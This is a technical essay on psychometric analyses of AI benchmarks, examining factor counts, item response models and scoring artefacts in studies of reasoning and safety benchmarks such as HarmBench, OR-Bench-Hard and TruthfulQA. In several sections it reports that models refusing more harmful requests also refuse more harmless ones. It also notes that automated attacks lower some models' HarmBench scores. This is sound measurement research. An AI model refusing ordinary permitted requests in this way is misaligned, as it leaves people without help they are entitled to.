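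### What the repeated analyses test

Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch and got the same two factors each time, which it takes as a sign that the result is stable. To illustrate, suppose the two abilities are uncorrelated and we turn the axes by 45 degrees.

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety (sign flipped) | Turned factor 1 | Turned factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
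| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.41 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | −0.21 | −0.78 | −0.48 |

After the rotation, factor 1 looks like the overall quality of an AI model's training, since it is associated with both reasoning and refusing harmful requests. Factor 2 contrasts capability with caution. These factors fit the responses exactly as well as Ai2's. Without a rule for choosing the axes, fits from different random starts would usually end up at different angles. So either Ai2's procedure contains such a rule, or Ai2 aligned the solutions before comparing them.

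A sparse penalty would be one such rule. The absolute correlations in this table add up to 4.41 on Ai2's axes and 5.10 on the turned ones, so the penalty would favour axes close to Ai2's. The names are therefore reasonable if sparsity is a fair assumption.

If each repeat used the same response matrix, the repeats tested whether the optimiser reaches the same solution from different starting points. Passing this test is still useful evidence, because runs of similar models can disagree. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) used a sampler to fit models with two and three factors to 15 smaller benchmarks. A standard check compares several runs of the sampler and gives a value close to 1 if they agree. A common limit is 1.01, but in 28 of the 30 fits the worst parameter had a value of 1.09 or more. Some of this disagreement may come only from the rotation problem.

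Repeating a fit on the same data doesn't show whether other AI models would produce the same factors. Ai2 could test this by refitting BenchMIRT to random halves of the 100 AI models, or by leaving out one model lineage at a time, but its announcement describes no such test. Ai2 reports that all 100 came out by March 2025, about a year and a half before it published the results, so we don't know whether newer models differ along the same two factors.

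The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. Ai2 withheld the labels from the fitting procedure, but it had already chosen six reasoning benchmarks and ten from a safety suite. We would expect that selection to produce roughly a reasoning factor and a safety factor. The exceptions, such as BBQ, are more informative because the selection didn't make them likely. Ai2 says that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different factors, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found three factors in a set of eight safety benchmarks.

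### Prediction without interpretation

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out responses, compared with 70% for a simpler method that assumes an AI model does about as well on each item as on the benchmark overall. This shows that the item estimates contain useful information, but the improvement isn't evidence for two factors, because the simpler method ignores differences in difficulty between items.

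Suppose an AI model passes 90% of the easy half of a benchmark and 30% of the hard half. Its average is 60%, so the simpler method predicts a pass on every item and is right 60% of the time. Predicting passes on the easy half and failures on the hard half is right 80% of the time, and this requires only one ability factor. Comparing the two-factor fit with a one-factor fit would show how much the second factor adds, but Ai2's announcement doesn't include that comparison.

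When Ai2 ranked AI models by their predicted performance on randomly held-out items, the plain average did slightly better than BenchMIRT. This is not very surprising, because random held-out items resemble the items that went into the average, and the average includes any skill specific to the benchmark, which BenchMIRT's two broad factors leave out.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, used MIRT purely for prediction. They collected the responses of 65 AI models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted the item parameters to 55 AI models and tested the method on the other ten. Their equation has a general ability that counts equally in every factor sum, plus further factors with loadings:

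P(Y_ij = 1) = σ(a_j(θ_iG + B_j'θ_i − b_j))

For each new AI model, the algorithm picks the item that should most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions, uses the result to update its estimate of the model's abilities, and repeats. After 16 items, its predictions of the model's accuracy on 112 other tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. When the algorithm also took into account the number of tokens (word fragments) each item required, the model had to process only 22,000 tokens, instead of 141,000, for the predictions to be this close.

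This is a harder test than filling gaps in a table, but the 112 tasks were new only to the ten test models. The other 55 models had already answered them, so the method had estimates of every item's difficulty and loadings.

None of this requires interpretable factors, so an evaluator can save money even if nobody can name them. Once Krumdick and colleagues have fitted the equation, rotating the factors other than the general one would leave the predictions unchanged. It would also leave the choice of the next item unchanged, because the selection formula depends only on quantities that a rotation preserves.

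For the same reason, a weakness in their sparsity penalty does little harm to prediction. They describe an absolute-value penalty on the loadings for a version of the equation without the separate general ability. In that version, dividing an item's loadings and difficulty by ten and multiplying its discrimination by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts that item's penalty to a tenth. The penalty therefore has little effect on which loadings are set to zero, which would be a serious problem for someone trying to infer a capability structure from the loadings.

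The number of factors is also more like a setting tuned for accuracy here than a count of real capabilities. Krumdick and colleagues chose three by parallel analysis, but the best number for prediction depended on the amount of data. Two factors worked well with few tasks and items but poorly with many items, while larger numbers did well when there was plenty of data. A count of real capabilities shouldn't change because an evaluator asks more questions.

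Good predictions are weak evidence for particular factors. With 16 items, a one-factor fit did about as well as the multidimensional one, so the extra factors contributed little to the result of under 7 points. They helped more with 128 items, where the multidimensional fit had the lower error on every task. When the methods chose all their items in advance, a regression that predicts each task directly from the observed responses, without estimating abilities, became more accurate than both fits at 1,024 items.

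## Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Ai2's results did not show whether its safety factor was a general readiness to refuse or an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, an August 2026 study by Rivera, Shah, Africa and Voudouris, provides better evidence because one of its eight benchmarks tests only whether AI models answer harmless requests. The researchers tested 192 models and found three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

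| Benchmark | Stated purpose | Scoring method | Items | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
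| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Similarity to reference answers | 817 | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String match | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String match | 200 | Contextual harm |

The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) tests whether safeguards still work when the style of a request changes. The item counts leave out items that all the AI models passed or all of them failed. For the factor analysis, the researchers kept the 134 AI models with a valid score on every item. Within that group, scores still varied on 5,055 items.

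### One ability per benchmark

Rivera and colleagues first fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, which gave every AI model eight abilities. They then ran a factor analysis on the resulting table of 134 rows and 8 columns. This table has many more rows than columns, as in human testing.

The first stage still has to estimate a discrimination for each item from fewer than 200 AI models. If the stronger half of the models all pass an item and the weaker half all fail it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. With few AI models, this split can happen by chance.

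To see how much this mattered, they randomly split the AI models into two halves and fitted each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second, averaging over ten random splits.

| Benchmark | Discrimination kept without priors | Discrimination kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
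| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, a group of AdvBench items with an average discrimination of 5 in one half would average only 1.4 in the other. The log-normal prior on discriminations and the normal prior on intercepts make extreme values less likely.

The prior by itself produces some of the improvement. A prior strong enough to set every discrimination to 1 would give 100% retention, even though the estimates would contain no information about the items. Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, so this effect probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Comparing how the items rank in the two halves would be a better test, because shrinking all the values towards each other doesn't by itself make the rankings agree.

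Model selection also shows that the data contain little information about each item. BIC selects equal discriminations, as in the Rasch model, on seven of the eight benchmarks. Rivera and colleagues kept the 2PL because AIC and likelihood-ratio tests supported it on all eight, and because the fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark.

Unstable discriminations probably do limited harm to the eight ability estimates, since each depends on at least 200 items. They are a bigger problem for inferring a capability structure from individual item loadings. Rivera and colleagues don't report a split-half test of the three factors themselves.

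### Why the two stages amount to a restricted MIRT model

The two-stage design corresponds to a MIRT model with eight correlated abilities, in which each item depends only on the ability for its own benchmark:

P(Y_ij = 1) = σ(a_j θ_ib + d_j)

θ_i ~ N(0, Φ)

Here b is the benchmark that contains item j, and Φ is the 8 × 8 matrix of correlations between abilities. Within a single benchmark, this is an ordinary 2PL, so we can estimate each benchmark's items separately. This loses a little information about the items, although Rivera and colleagues say it loses none. An AI model's results on HarmBench also help to estimate its SORRY-Bench ability, and separate estimation ignores them. With hundreds of items per benchmark, the loss should be small.

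The second stage explains Φ by three shared factors:

θ_ib = λ_b1 f_i1 + λ_b2 f_i2 + λ_b3 f_i3 + u_ib

The f's are the AI model's positions on the shared factors, the λs are the benchmark's loadings, and u_ib is the part of the ability specific to that benchmark. Substituting this into the first equation gives item j a loading of a_j λ_bk on factor k, so all the items in a benchmark have loadings in the same proportions. For example, if a benchmark has loadings of 0.9 and 0.1 on two factors, an item with discrimination 2 has loadings of 1.8 and 0.2.

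With this restriction, the eight-ability model has 10,138 parameters (5,055 discriminations, 5,055 intercepts and 28 correlations), about half the 20,217 in an unrestricted three-factor model fit to the same items.

The drawback is that this approach assumes all items in a benchmark measure the same thing. That assumption is doubtful for HarmBench, where Stewart and colleagues rejected a single dimension, and for WildJailbreak, where Ai2 found harmful and harmless items on different factors. If a benchmark mixes two abilities, its single estimate blends them, and the second stage can't separate them.

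Measurement error also lowers the correlations in the second stage. If two ability estimates have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(r₁r₂). With reliabilities of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.64 would appear as 0.58. Rivera and colleagues therefore regard their correlations as conservative, which is right as long as no item depends on two abilities.

### How many factors the eight abilities need

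One factor explains 47% of the variance in the table of abilities, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. The last figure is for the eight ability estimates, not the 5,055 items, although a post accompanying *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes it as variation "across all the items". Each benchmark contributes 12.5% of the total variance, so the third factor adds about two-thirds of one benchmark's share.

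Rivera and colleagues also used two fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the factors fit than a statistical model in which the benchmarks are uncorrelated. A value of 1 is perfect, and researchers usually accept values above 0.95. The CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how badly a solution misses the observed correlations, allowing for its number of free parameters. Values below 0.06 indicate a close fit. The RMSEA was 0.32 with one factor and fell with each added factor, but never below 0.06.

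A three-factor model leaves few degrees of freedom for testing its fit. Eight benchmarks have 28 correlations between them. A one-factor model uses 8 parameters to explain these, leaving 20 degrees of freedom. A three-factor model uses 21 and leaves 7, and a four-factor model would leave only 2. A high CFI with three factors is therefore weaker evidence for the model than it would be with twenty benchmarks.

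Rivera and colleagues used parallel analysis to compare their eigenvalues with those from 1,000 random tables. Three eigenvalues exceeded the random ones when the analysis used only the variance that benchmarks share, as their factor analysis does, but only two did when it used the total variance, as in principal component analysis. They consider the second version prone to finding too few factors. They conclude that there are at least two abilities, and say they "cannot cleanly adjudicate between two or three dimensions".

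With only two factors, contextual harm would probably merge with refusal strictness, because they correlate at 0.65, whereas truthfulness and refusal strictness correlate at only 0.01.

### Fitting the items directly

To check the restriction, Rivera and colleagues also fitted exploratory MIRT models to all 5,055 items, letting every item load on every dimension. They fixed the axes by setting some loadings to zero and used a normal prior to keep the others from getting too large. This prior doesn't shrink loadings to exactly zero, so the fit isn't sparse.

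They tested each fit on AI models that were not used to produce it, which is the harder kind of held-out test. In each of five rounds, they estimated the item parameters from about 107 AI models and calculated the probability of the complete response patterns of the other 27 or so, averaging over those models' possible abilities.

| Dimensions | Held-out log-likelihood | Gain in nats | AIC | BIC |
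|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | – | 552,807 | 582,104 |
| 2 | −266,803 | 14,718 | 526,926 | 570,869 |
| 3 | −260,009 | 6,794 | 514,439 | 573,025 |
| 4 | −257,724 | 2,286 | 509,751 | 582,976 |

The held-out likelihood is still rising at four dimensions, though each gain is smaller than the one before. The fourth dimension adds only 0.003 nats per response (a nat is one unit of log-likelihood when we use natural logarithms), but this adds up to 17 nats per AI model. It makes a new AI model's full set of answers about 26 million times more probable, on a geometric average. Choosing three dimensions from this column is therefore a judgment that the gains have become small enough to stop there.

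AIC never rises as dimensions are added, so it doesn't select a number within the range tested. BIC selects two dimensions when n is the number of AI models, as Rivera and colleagues count it. Each added dimension then increases the penalty by about 24,700 points. The second improves the fit by about 36,000 points, which outweighs the penalty, but the third improves it by only about 22,600. If n were the number of responses (677,370), the penalty would be about 67,800 points per dimension and BIC would select one dimension.

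We shouldn't expect the item-level fit to stop improving at three dimensions, even if three factors correctly summarise the correlations between the two-stage model's eight abilities. Each ability is also partly specific to its benchmark, so a fourth or fifth dimension could improve predictions by capturing something specific to one large benchmark. Each benchmark counts equally in the table of abilities, but larger ones have more influence on which dimensions come first in the item-level fit. OR-Bench-Hard has 26% of the items, while the two contextual harm benchmarks together have 14%.

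Rivera and colleagues report that the loadings, averaged within each benchmark, reproduce the structure they found in two stages. They give averages only for refusal strictness, which already appears in the one-dimensional fit. These are 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. They are good evidence for that factor, but weaker evidence that no item loads on two abilities, because an average can hide items that differ from the rest of their benchmark.

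They also ran a permutation test on the correlations between items. Shuffling each item's results among the AI models keeps its pass rate but destroys its correlation with other items. The real table had 22 components that stood out from those in the shuffled tables. They treat 22 as an upper bound because the method overcounts when there are far fewer AI models than items. They also note that two components dominate, with a visible step at the third. Some of the 22 could come from near-duplicate questions.

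### Refusal strictness

The correlations support this name well. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones. If the factor were an ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the correlations with OR-Bench-Hard should be positive.

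Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had already found the same trade-off in *OR-Bench*, where the rank correlation between rejecting toxic prompts and rejecting harmless ones was 0.89 across 32 AI models. They made the harmless prompts by having a language model rewrite toxic ones, then used three other language models to filter out any that were still harmful. They estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that passed this filter might be toxic. The share could be higher in the hard subset, which contains prompts that several leading AI models refused, but it would have to be much higher to explain correlations this strong.

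*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* also found a strong inverse relationship between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. In its item-level analysis, separate abilities for the two kinds of benchmark predicted responses better than a shared one. This seems to conflict with Rivera and colleagues' result, but the analysis used the Rasch model, in which a single ability can't make an AI model better at one benchmark and worse at the other. Rivera and colleagues' item-level fit used a 2PL model that allows negative loadings, so one factor can represent both kinds of benchmark.

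The opposite signs make a plain average misleading. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard have a mean pairwise correlation of −0.18, so their scores partly cancel out. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raises the mean to 0.78. A test of 25 adaptively chosen items then recovers the ranking on the combined score with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. But the reversed average measures strictness rather than safety, because AI models score higher on it when they refuse harmless requests.

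### Truthfulness and contextual harm

The other two names are harder to defend. Do-Not-Answer is meant to test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet it shares a factor with TruthfulQA. This may be because *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) counts a response as safe if it refuses, disputes the question's assumptions, or gives general advice with suitable disclaimers. Many TruthfulQA questions also require disputing a false assumption. But only 155 of the original 939 Do-Not-Answer questions concern misinformation, so this may explain only part of the overlap.

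Truthfulness and refusal are also less separate than their factor correlation of 0.01 suggests. AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56. If AHB depended only on refusal strictness and TruthfulQA only on truthfulness, their correlation under the three-factor solution would be at most 0.01 in magnitude. At least one of them must therefore load on more than one factor.

The contextual harm factor has a stranger pair of benchmarks, Health-ORSC-Bench and AdvBench. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe *Health-ORSC-Bench* as 31,920 harmless health prompts that look risky, used to measure over-refusal and whether AI models can give safe, useful answers. AdvBench consists of harmful requests. The factor correlates positively with refusal strictness. We would expect Health-ORSC-Bench to correlate negatively with refusal, as OR-Bench-Hard does, if passing an item meant answering a harmless question.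 Perhaps refusals counted as passes, or the 200 items came from the toxic prompts that Zhang and colleagues used alongside the harmless ones. Rivera and colleagues don't say which prompts they used.

Differences in scoring method could also explain all three factors. Language models scored all four refusal strictness benchmarks and none of the others. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two scored by string match, which looks for set phrases in the response. An AI model that refuses in unusual words could do badly on both, regardless of how it handles harmful requests. The third factor might therefore partly reflect how AI models word their refusals.

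This is a realistic concern. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). However, Cui and colleagues found that keyword matching and GPT-4 gave refusal rates within 2.4 percentage points of each other for two AI models. Those models were older, and Zhang and colleagues note that newer ones increasingly avoid flat refusals, which are the easiest to detect by keyword. Rescoring the existing AdvBench responses with a language model would be an easy way to test this. If AdvBench then moved to the refusal strictness factor, the name "contextual harm" would be hard to justify.

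### Factors with only two benchmarks

Even if the scoring isn't to blame, two benchmarks are very few for defining a factor. Suppose truthfulness is uncorrelated with the other factors and only TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer load on it. The only evidence about their loadings is their correlation of 0.52, which must equal the product of the two loadings. Loadings of 0.72 and 0.72 fit, but so do 0.95 and 0.55 in either order. So the factor could be almost the same as TruthfulQA, almost the same as Do-Not-Answer, or halfway between them.

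A third benchmark would settle this. With three correlations, the first loading satisfies

λ₁² = ρ₁₂ρ₁₃ / ρ₂₃

and similar formulas give the other two. This is one reason for the convention of keeping at least three items per factor, which *Evaluating Search System Explainability with Psychometrics and Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes. Correlations with benchmarks outside the pair can also help, as AHB's correlation with TruthfulQA may do here, but then the factor is no longer defined by the two benchmarks that gave it its name.

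The total number of benchmarks is also close to the minimum. According to *When it counts* (2023), an exploratory analysis with k factors needs at least 2k + 1 measurements that depend on the factors. Three factors need seven, so at most one of the eight benchmarks could be unrelated to the factors. Four factors would need nine, so the suite is too small to establish a fourth factor by this method, whatever abilities the AI models have.

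The last two factors also depend heavily on which benchmarks are in the suite. Without AdvBench, Health-ORSC would be the only benchmark measuring contextual harm, which would then probably appear as variation specific to that benchmark instead of as a factor. Refusal strictness has four benchmarks, so removing any one of them would be much less likely to eliminate it.

Rivera and colleagues call their factor names "summaries of loading patterns, not necessarily validated constructs", and in their post they say they "eyeballed" the patterns carefully. Validating the names would require new benchmarks for truthfulness and contextual harm, preferably scored in several ways, and advance predictions of which factor each benchmark would load on.

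## HarmBench: many factor counts fit equally well

Rivera and colleagues gave each AI model a single ability for all of HarmBench, which makes sense only if the items measure the same thing. Stewart and colleagues tested whether one attribute can explain how 81 AI models did on the benchmark. They call this attribute harmful refusal, a model's tendency to decline dangerous or forbidden requests. They rejected a single ability, but their fits give very little information about how many there are.

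### The pass rule and the saturated data sets

The responses come from *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a public leaderboard that averages scores from five benchmarks. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade the responses on four of them. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks on a five-point scale. Under this rule, 67% of HarmBench responses pass. Two of the 400 items dropped out, leaving 398.

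Three other data sets in HELM Safety might measure refusal of harmful requests: SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest. They were too saturated to use, with pass rates between 92% and 94%. At 93%, about six of the 81 AI models fail each item on average. Factors have to be inferred from which items the same models fail, but two unrelated items would share 0.4 failures on average by chance, so one shared failure is almost no evidence that two items measure the same factor.

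The leaderboard's ranking depends heavily on HarmBench for the same reason. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists six AI models' scores, which range from 0.40 (Grok-4) to 0.98 (GPT-5) on HarmBench but only from 0.92 to 1.00 on the other four benchmarks. HarmBench accounts for about four-fifths of the difference between Grok-4's and GPT-5's average scores.

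### One ability is too few

Stewart and colleagues split the responses at random five times, hiding a fifth each time. For each split, they ran every fit from 20 random starts and kept the run that best explained the training responses. They reported the held-out log-losses below. We calculated the training log-losses from their AIC values by subtracting 2k, which leaves −2 ln L, and dividing by twice the number of training responses (about 25,790).

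| Fit | Abilities | Parameters | Training log-loss | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal discriminations (Rasch) | 1 | 479 | 0.314 | 0.330 |
| 2PL | 1 | 877 | 0.466 | 0.470 |
| With guessing parameter | 1 | 1,275 | 0.292 | 0.322 |
| Exploratory 2PL | 2 | 1,754 | 0.244 | 0.287 |
| Exploratory 2PL | 3 | 2,631 | 0.243 | 0.284 |
| Exploratory 2PL | 5 | 4,385 | 0.243 | 0.282 |
| Exploratory 2PL | 10 | 8,770 | 0.247 | 0.284 |
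| Exploratory with guessing parameter | 3 | 3,029 | 0.207 | 0.261 |
| Three response types, equal discriminations | 3 | 641 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| Three response types, 2PL | 3 | 1,039 | 0.225 | 0.258 |
| Seven harm domains, 2PL | 7 | 1,363 | 0.218 | 0.255 |

The drop from 0.470 with one ability to 0.287 with two exaggerates the case for a second ability. The Rasch model is a special case of the 2PL, so the best 2PL solution must fit the training responses at least as well. The fitted 2PL did far worse, at 0.466 against 0.314 for the Rasch model. Stewart and colleagues used variational inference, an approximate Bayesian method that also takes a prior into account, so some gap is possible, but one this large suggests that the fit ended far from the best solution.

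A later result supports this. With the copyright items removed, the one-ability 2PL had a log-loss of 0.293 on the rest. If it had done as well on those other items in the full table, its log-loss on the copyright items would have to be about 1.0, much worse than the 0.69 from guessing 50% every time.

A fairer comparison keeps the response curve the same and changes only the number of abilities. With equal discriminations, going from one ability to three, one for each response type, lowers the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263. This adds only 162 parameters, two for each of the 81 AI models.

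The best one-ability fit (0.322) also predicts the hidden responses clearly worse than the 2PL with three response types (0.258). The difference was between 0.060 and 0.067 in all five splits, and in each split the worst of the 20 three-ability starts did better than the best of the 20 one-ability starts. Each AI model has about 80 hidden responses, so a difference of 0.064 per response makes a model's hidden results about 160 times more probable under the better fit.

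A single ability still predicts held-out results well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* describes a separate Rasch fit to the same leaderboard data. That fit assigns a randomly chosen held-out pass a higher probability of passing than a randomly chosen held-out failure 92% of the time. One number is fine for a rough ranking, but it mixes different behaviours.

### Why the curve is flat from two to ten

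Every exploratory 2PL fit with two to ten abilities has a held-out log-loss between 0.282 and 0.287. The standard deviation across splits is 0.004 to 0.007, so the slightly lower values at five and nine abilities are not meaningful.

A large failure of the one-ability fit is enough to reject a single ability, but counting abilities requires the gain from each additional one to stand out from the noise. HarmBench has 25 harassment items, about 6% of the total. If a separate harassment ability lowered the log-loss on those items by 0.05, the overall log-loss would fall by only 0.003. A real ability could therefore matter a good deal for harassment without showing up in this comparison.

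The flat curve isn't good evidence that two abilities are enough, either. Each added dimension adds 398 loadings and 81 abilities. By the usual rule of thumb, each parameter that fits only noise still raises twice the log-likelihood by about one. Going from two dimensions to ten should therefore have lowered the training log-loss from 0.244 to about 0.17 even if the extra dimensions fit only noise, but it was 0.247 with ten. The larger fits seem to have made little use of their extra dimensions, perhaps because of the priors or because the optimisation stopped at poor solutions.

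Of the exploratory 2PL fits with more than one ability, the two-ability fit has the lowest AIC and BIC. But the one-ability Rasch fit has a lower BIC still, at 21,066 compared with 30,421. An analyst who relied on BIC and ignored HarmBench's labels would therefore have kept a single ability.

These criteria also depend on a questionable parameter count. Stewart and colleagues give each item a separate difficulty on every dimension. *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective* (Ackerman and Ma, 2024) explains that the data can determine only one difficulty per item, however many dimensions there are. So 796 of the 2,631 parameters in the exploratory fit with three abilities are redundant. Correcting the count doesn't change either preference, but it makes the comparison with the confirmatory fits less lopsided.

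### Zeros that people supplied

The confirmatory fits use HarmBench's own labels. One has three factors, for direct, scenario and copyright requests, and the other has seven, for kinds of harm such as cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. They predict almost equally well, at 0.258 and 0.255, and Stewart and colleagues prefer the three-factor version because it is simpler.

Both beat the exploratory 2PL fits, which have more freedom. The exploratory fit must have missed a better solution, because its equation can represent the confirmatory solution, yet it fits the training responses worse (0.243 against 0.225). Overfitting is the usual explanation when a freer model does worse, and with only about 65 training responses per item, three loadings and an intercept are harder to estimate reliably than one loading and an intercept. But overfitting would have made the exploratory fit look better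 on the training responses.

About 0.017 of the confirmatory fit's 0.026 held-out advantage was already present in training, and the other 0.009 came from a smaller drop in accuracy on the hidden responses. So the zeros probably helped mainly by making a good solution easier to find.

The labels also weren't essential for prediction. An exploratory fit with three abilities and a guessing parameter for each item reached 0.261, nearly as good as the labelled fits. But the labels fix the axes, which gives each factor a meaning.

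The three-factor fit is somewhat encouraging for sparse methods. It sets 796 of its 1,194 possible loadings to zero and predicts well, so a sparse description of HarmBench exists. But people chose which loadings to set to zero, so we can't tell from this fit whether an algorithm could find those zeros using results from 81 AI models.

PXL-EM could not return this exact pattern because it assumes uncorrelated abilities, so the correlations would show up as extra loadings. The L1-penalised likelihood with one anchor item per response type would be a closer match. Nobody appears to have published either analysis for HarmBench.

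### How distinct the three response types are

The estimated correlations between the factors are as follows.

| Factors | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Direct requests and requests in a scenario | 0.785 |
| Scenario and copyright | 0.603 |
| Direct and copyright | 0.451 |

Copyright is distinct from the other domains in the seven-factor fit too. It correlates with them at 0.34 to 0.64, while they mostly correlate with one another at 0.65 to 0.85.

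One general tendency plus specific ones could also produce the three correlations in the table. The formula for three measurements of one factor gives the general tendency loadings of 0.77 on direct requests, 0.59 on copyright and 1.02 on scenario requests. A standardised loading can't exceed 1, but with only 81 AI models, sampling error could explain the small excess. On this reading, the scenario items measure the general tendency almost perfectly, and the other two types each also measure a specific tendency.

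Stewart and colleagues refitted the models without the copyright items to check whether those items explain the whole result. Separate factors for direct and scenario requests then gave a log-loss of 0.278, compared with 0.293 for a single factor, and had the lower loss in all five splits. Spread over all 398 items, the 0.015 improvement is about 0.011, so most of the 0.064 advantage in the full data probably comes from separating out copyright.

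I am less confident in the split between direct and scenario requests. The difference of 0.015 is small compared with the fitting problems elsewhere in the results. The one-ability comparison also used the 2PL again, which had done worse than the simpler Rasch model on the full data. Fitting a Rasch model and a model with a guessing parameter to the same 298 items would make the comparison more convincing.

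### How a wrong response curve can look like a factor

The guessing parameter gives each item a minimum pass rate. Its name doesn't quite fit HarmBench, where an AI model with no tendency to refuse can still pass by failing to produce what the user requested, such as lyrics it hasn't memorized.

As in the earlier example of four-option questions, fitting a curve without this minimum can produce a second factor that only separates hard items from easy ones. Psychometricians have long called this kind of artefact in achievement tests a "difficulty factor", and *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* compares it with a similar problem in questionnaires. In the simulations in *Usefulness of the DETECT program for assessing the internal structure of dimensionality*, adding guessing to the data tended to raise an index of multidimensionality.

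A minimum pass rate is unlikely to be why HarmBench needs more than one ability. Adding the guessing parameter improves the one-ability 2PL from 0.470 to 0.322, which closes most of HarmBench's gap, but the Rasch model reaches 0.330 without it. As little as 0.008 of the improvement may therefore require a minimum pass rate. Adding the parameter to the three-response-type fit made prediction slightly worse, at 0.261.

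The results may also depart from the curve in other ways. For example, the strict pass rule may keep the maximum pass rate below 100%, since even a very cautious AI model fails whenever one judge wrongly takes off a point. Stewart and colleagues didn't fit a curve with such a maximum.

The same concern applies to their eigenvalue test, in which several eigenvalues exceeded the cut-off from random tables. The items in those tables were unrelated, so the test shows more structure than chance would produce. It can't distinguish a second ability from one ability with a badly shaped curve. Random tables generated from the best one-ability fit would be a better comparison.

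### Items that favour one developer

If harmful refusal alone determines the responses, two AI models with the same tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass any item, whoever built them. When they aren't, psychometricians speak of differential item functioning (DIF). Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic ones. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and calculated, for each item,

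α = (Σ_s A_s D_s / N_s) / (Σ_s B_s C_s / N_s)

Here A_s and B_s are the numbers of passes and failures by OpenAI models in band s, C_s and D_s are those for Anthropic models, and N_s is the total. A value of 1 means the two groups have the same odds of passing once ability is taken into account. Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 tables without developer differences and set the cut-off at the level that the most extreme item exceeded in 5% of them.

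Thirteen items exceeded the cut-off when AI models were matched on a single HarmBench ability, but only one did when the models were matched on the ability for each item's response type.

Ackerman and Ma's account of DIF predicts this pattern. DIF appears when items depend on a second ability and groups matched on the first ability still differ on the second. A mathematics test with long word problems, for example, can favour the group that reads better. Matching on all the relevant abilities shrinks the difference.

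The missing flags may also have a less interesting explanation. If something specific to Anthropic's training made its models refuse copyright requests more often, their estimated copyright ability would rise, and matching models on that estimate would hide the difference. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the missing flags as proof that developers are alike.

The decline is also less complete under a looser test, which gives each item its own 5% cut-off. We would expect about 20 of the 398 items to exceed the cut-off by chance, but 94 exceeded it with one ability and 50 with three. Some developer differences may therefore remain that are too weak for the strict test to detect.

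The groups are very small for this kind of analysis. If the models are spread evenly, each band has about seven OpenAI models and four Anthropic models. If six of the seven and two of the four pass an item, the odds ratio in that band is 6. If one more Anthropic model passes, the ratio falls to 2.

### What the hidden responses and the scoring leave out

All the log-losses come from hiding single responses, so they show only that extra abilities help predict missing responses for these 81 AI models. Some of the models are variants of each other, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended thinking. Hiding whole models, as Rivera and colleagues did, would better test whether the three response types also describe new models.

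The copyright factor may also depend on the scoring. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) scored copyright items with a hashing-based check for reproduced text, whereas HELM Safety uses its two judges. An AI model that invents lyrics would pass the original check, but a judge might mark it down for attempting the request. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat their analysis with the original scoring.

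HELM Safety's main HarmBench score also uses plain requests, without the attacks that Mazeika and colleagues built the benchmark to study. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine AI models with and without one automated attack. Under attack, Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 0.91 to 0.63 and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.85 to 0.77, which reversed their order. Resistance to attacks may be a separate ability that can't be detected from this response matrix.

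## Estimating or specifying which skills each item needs

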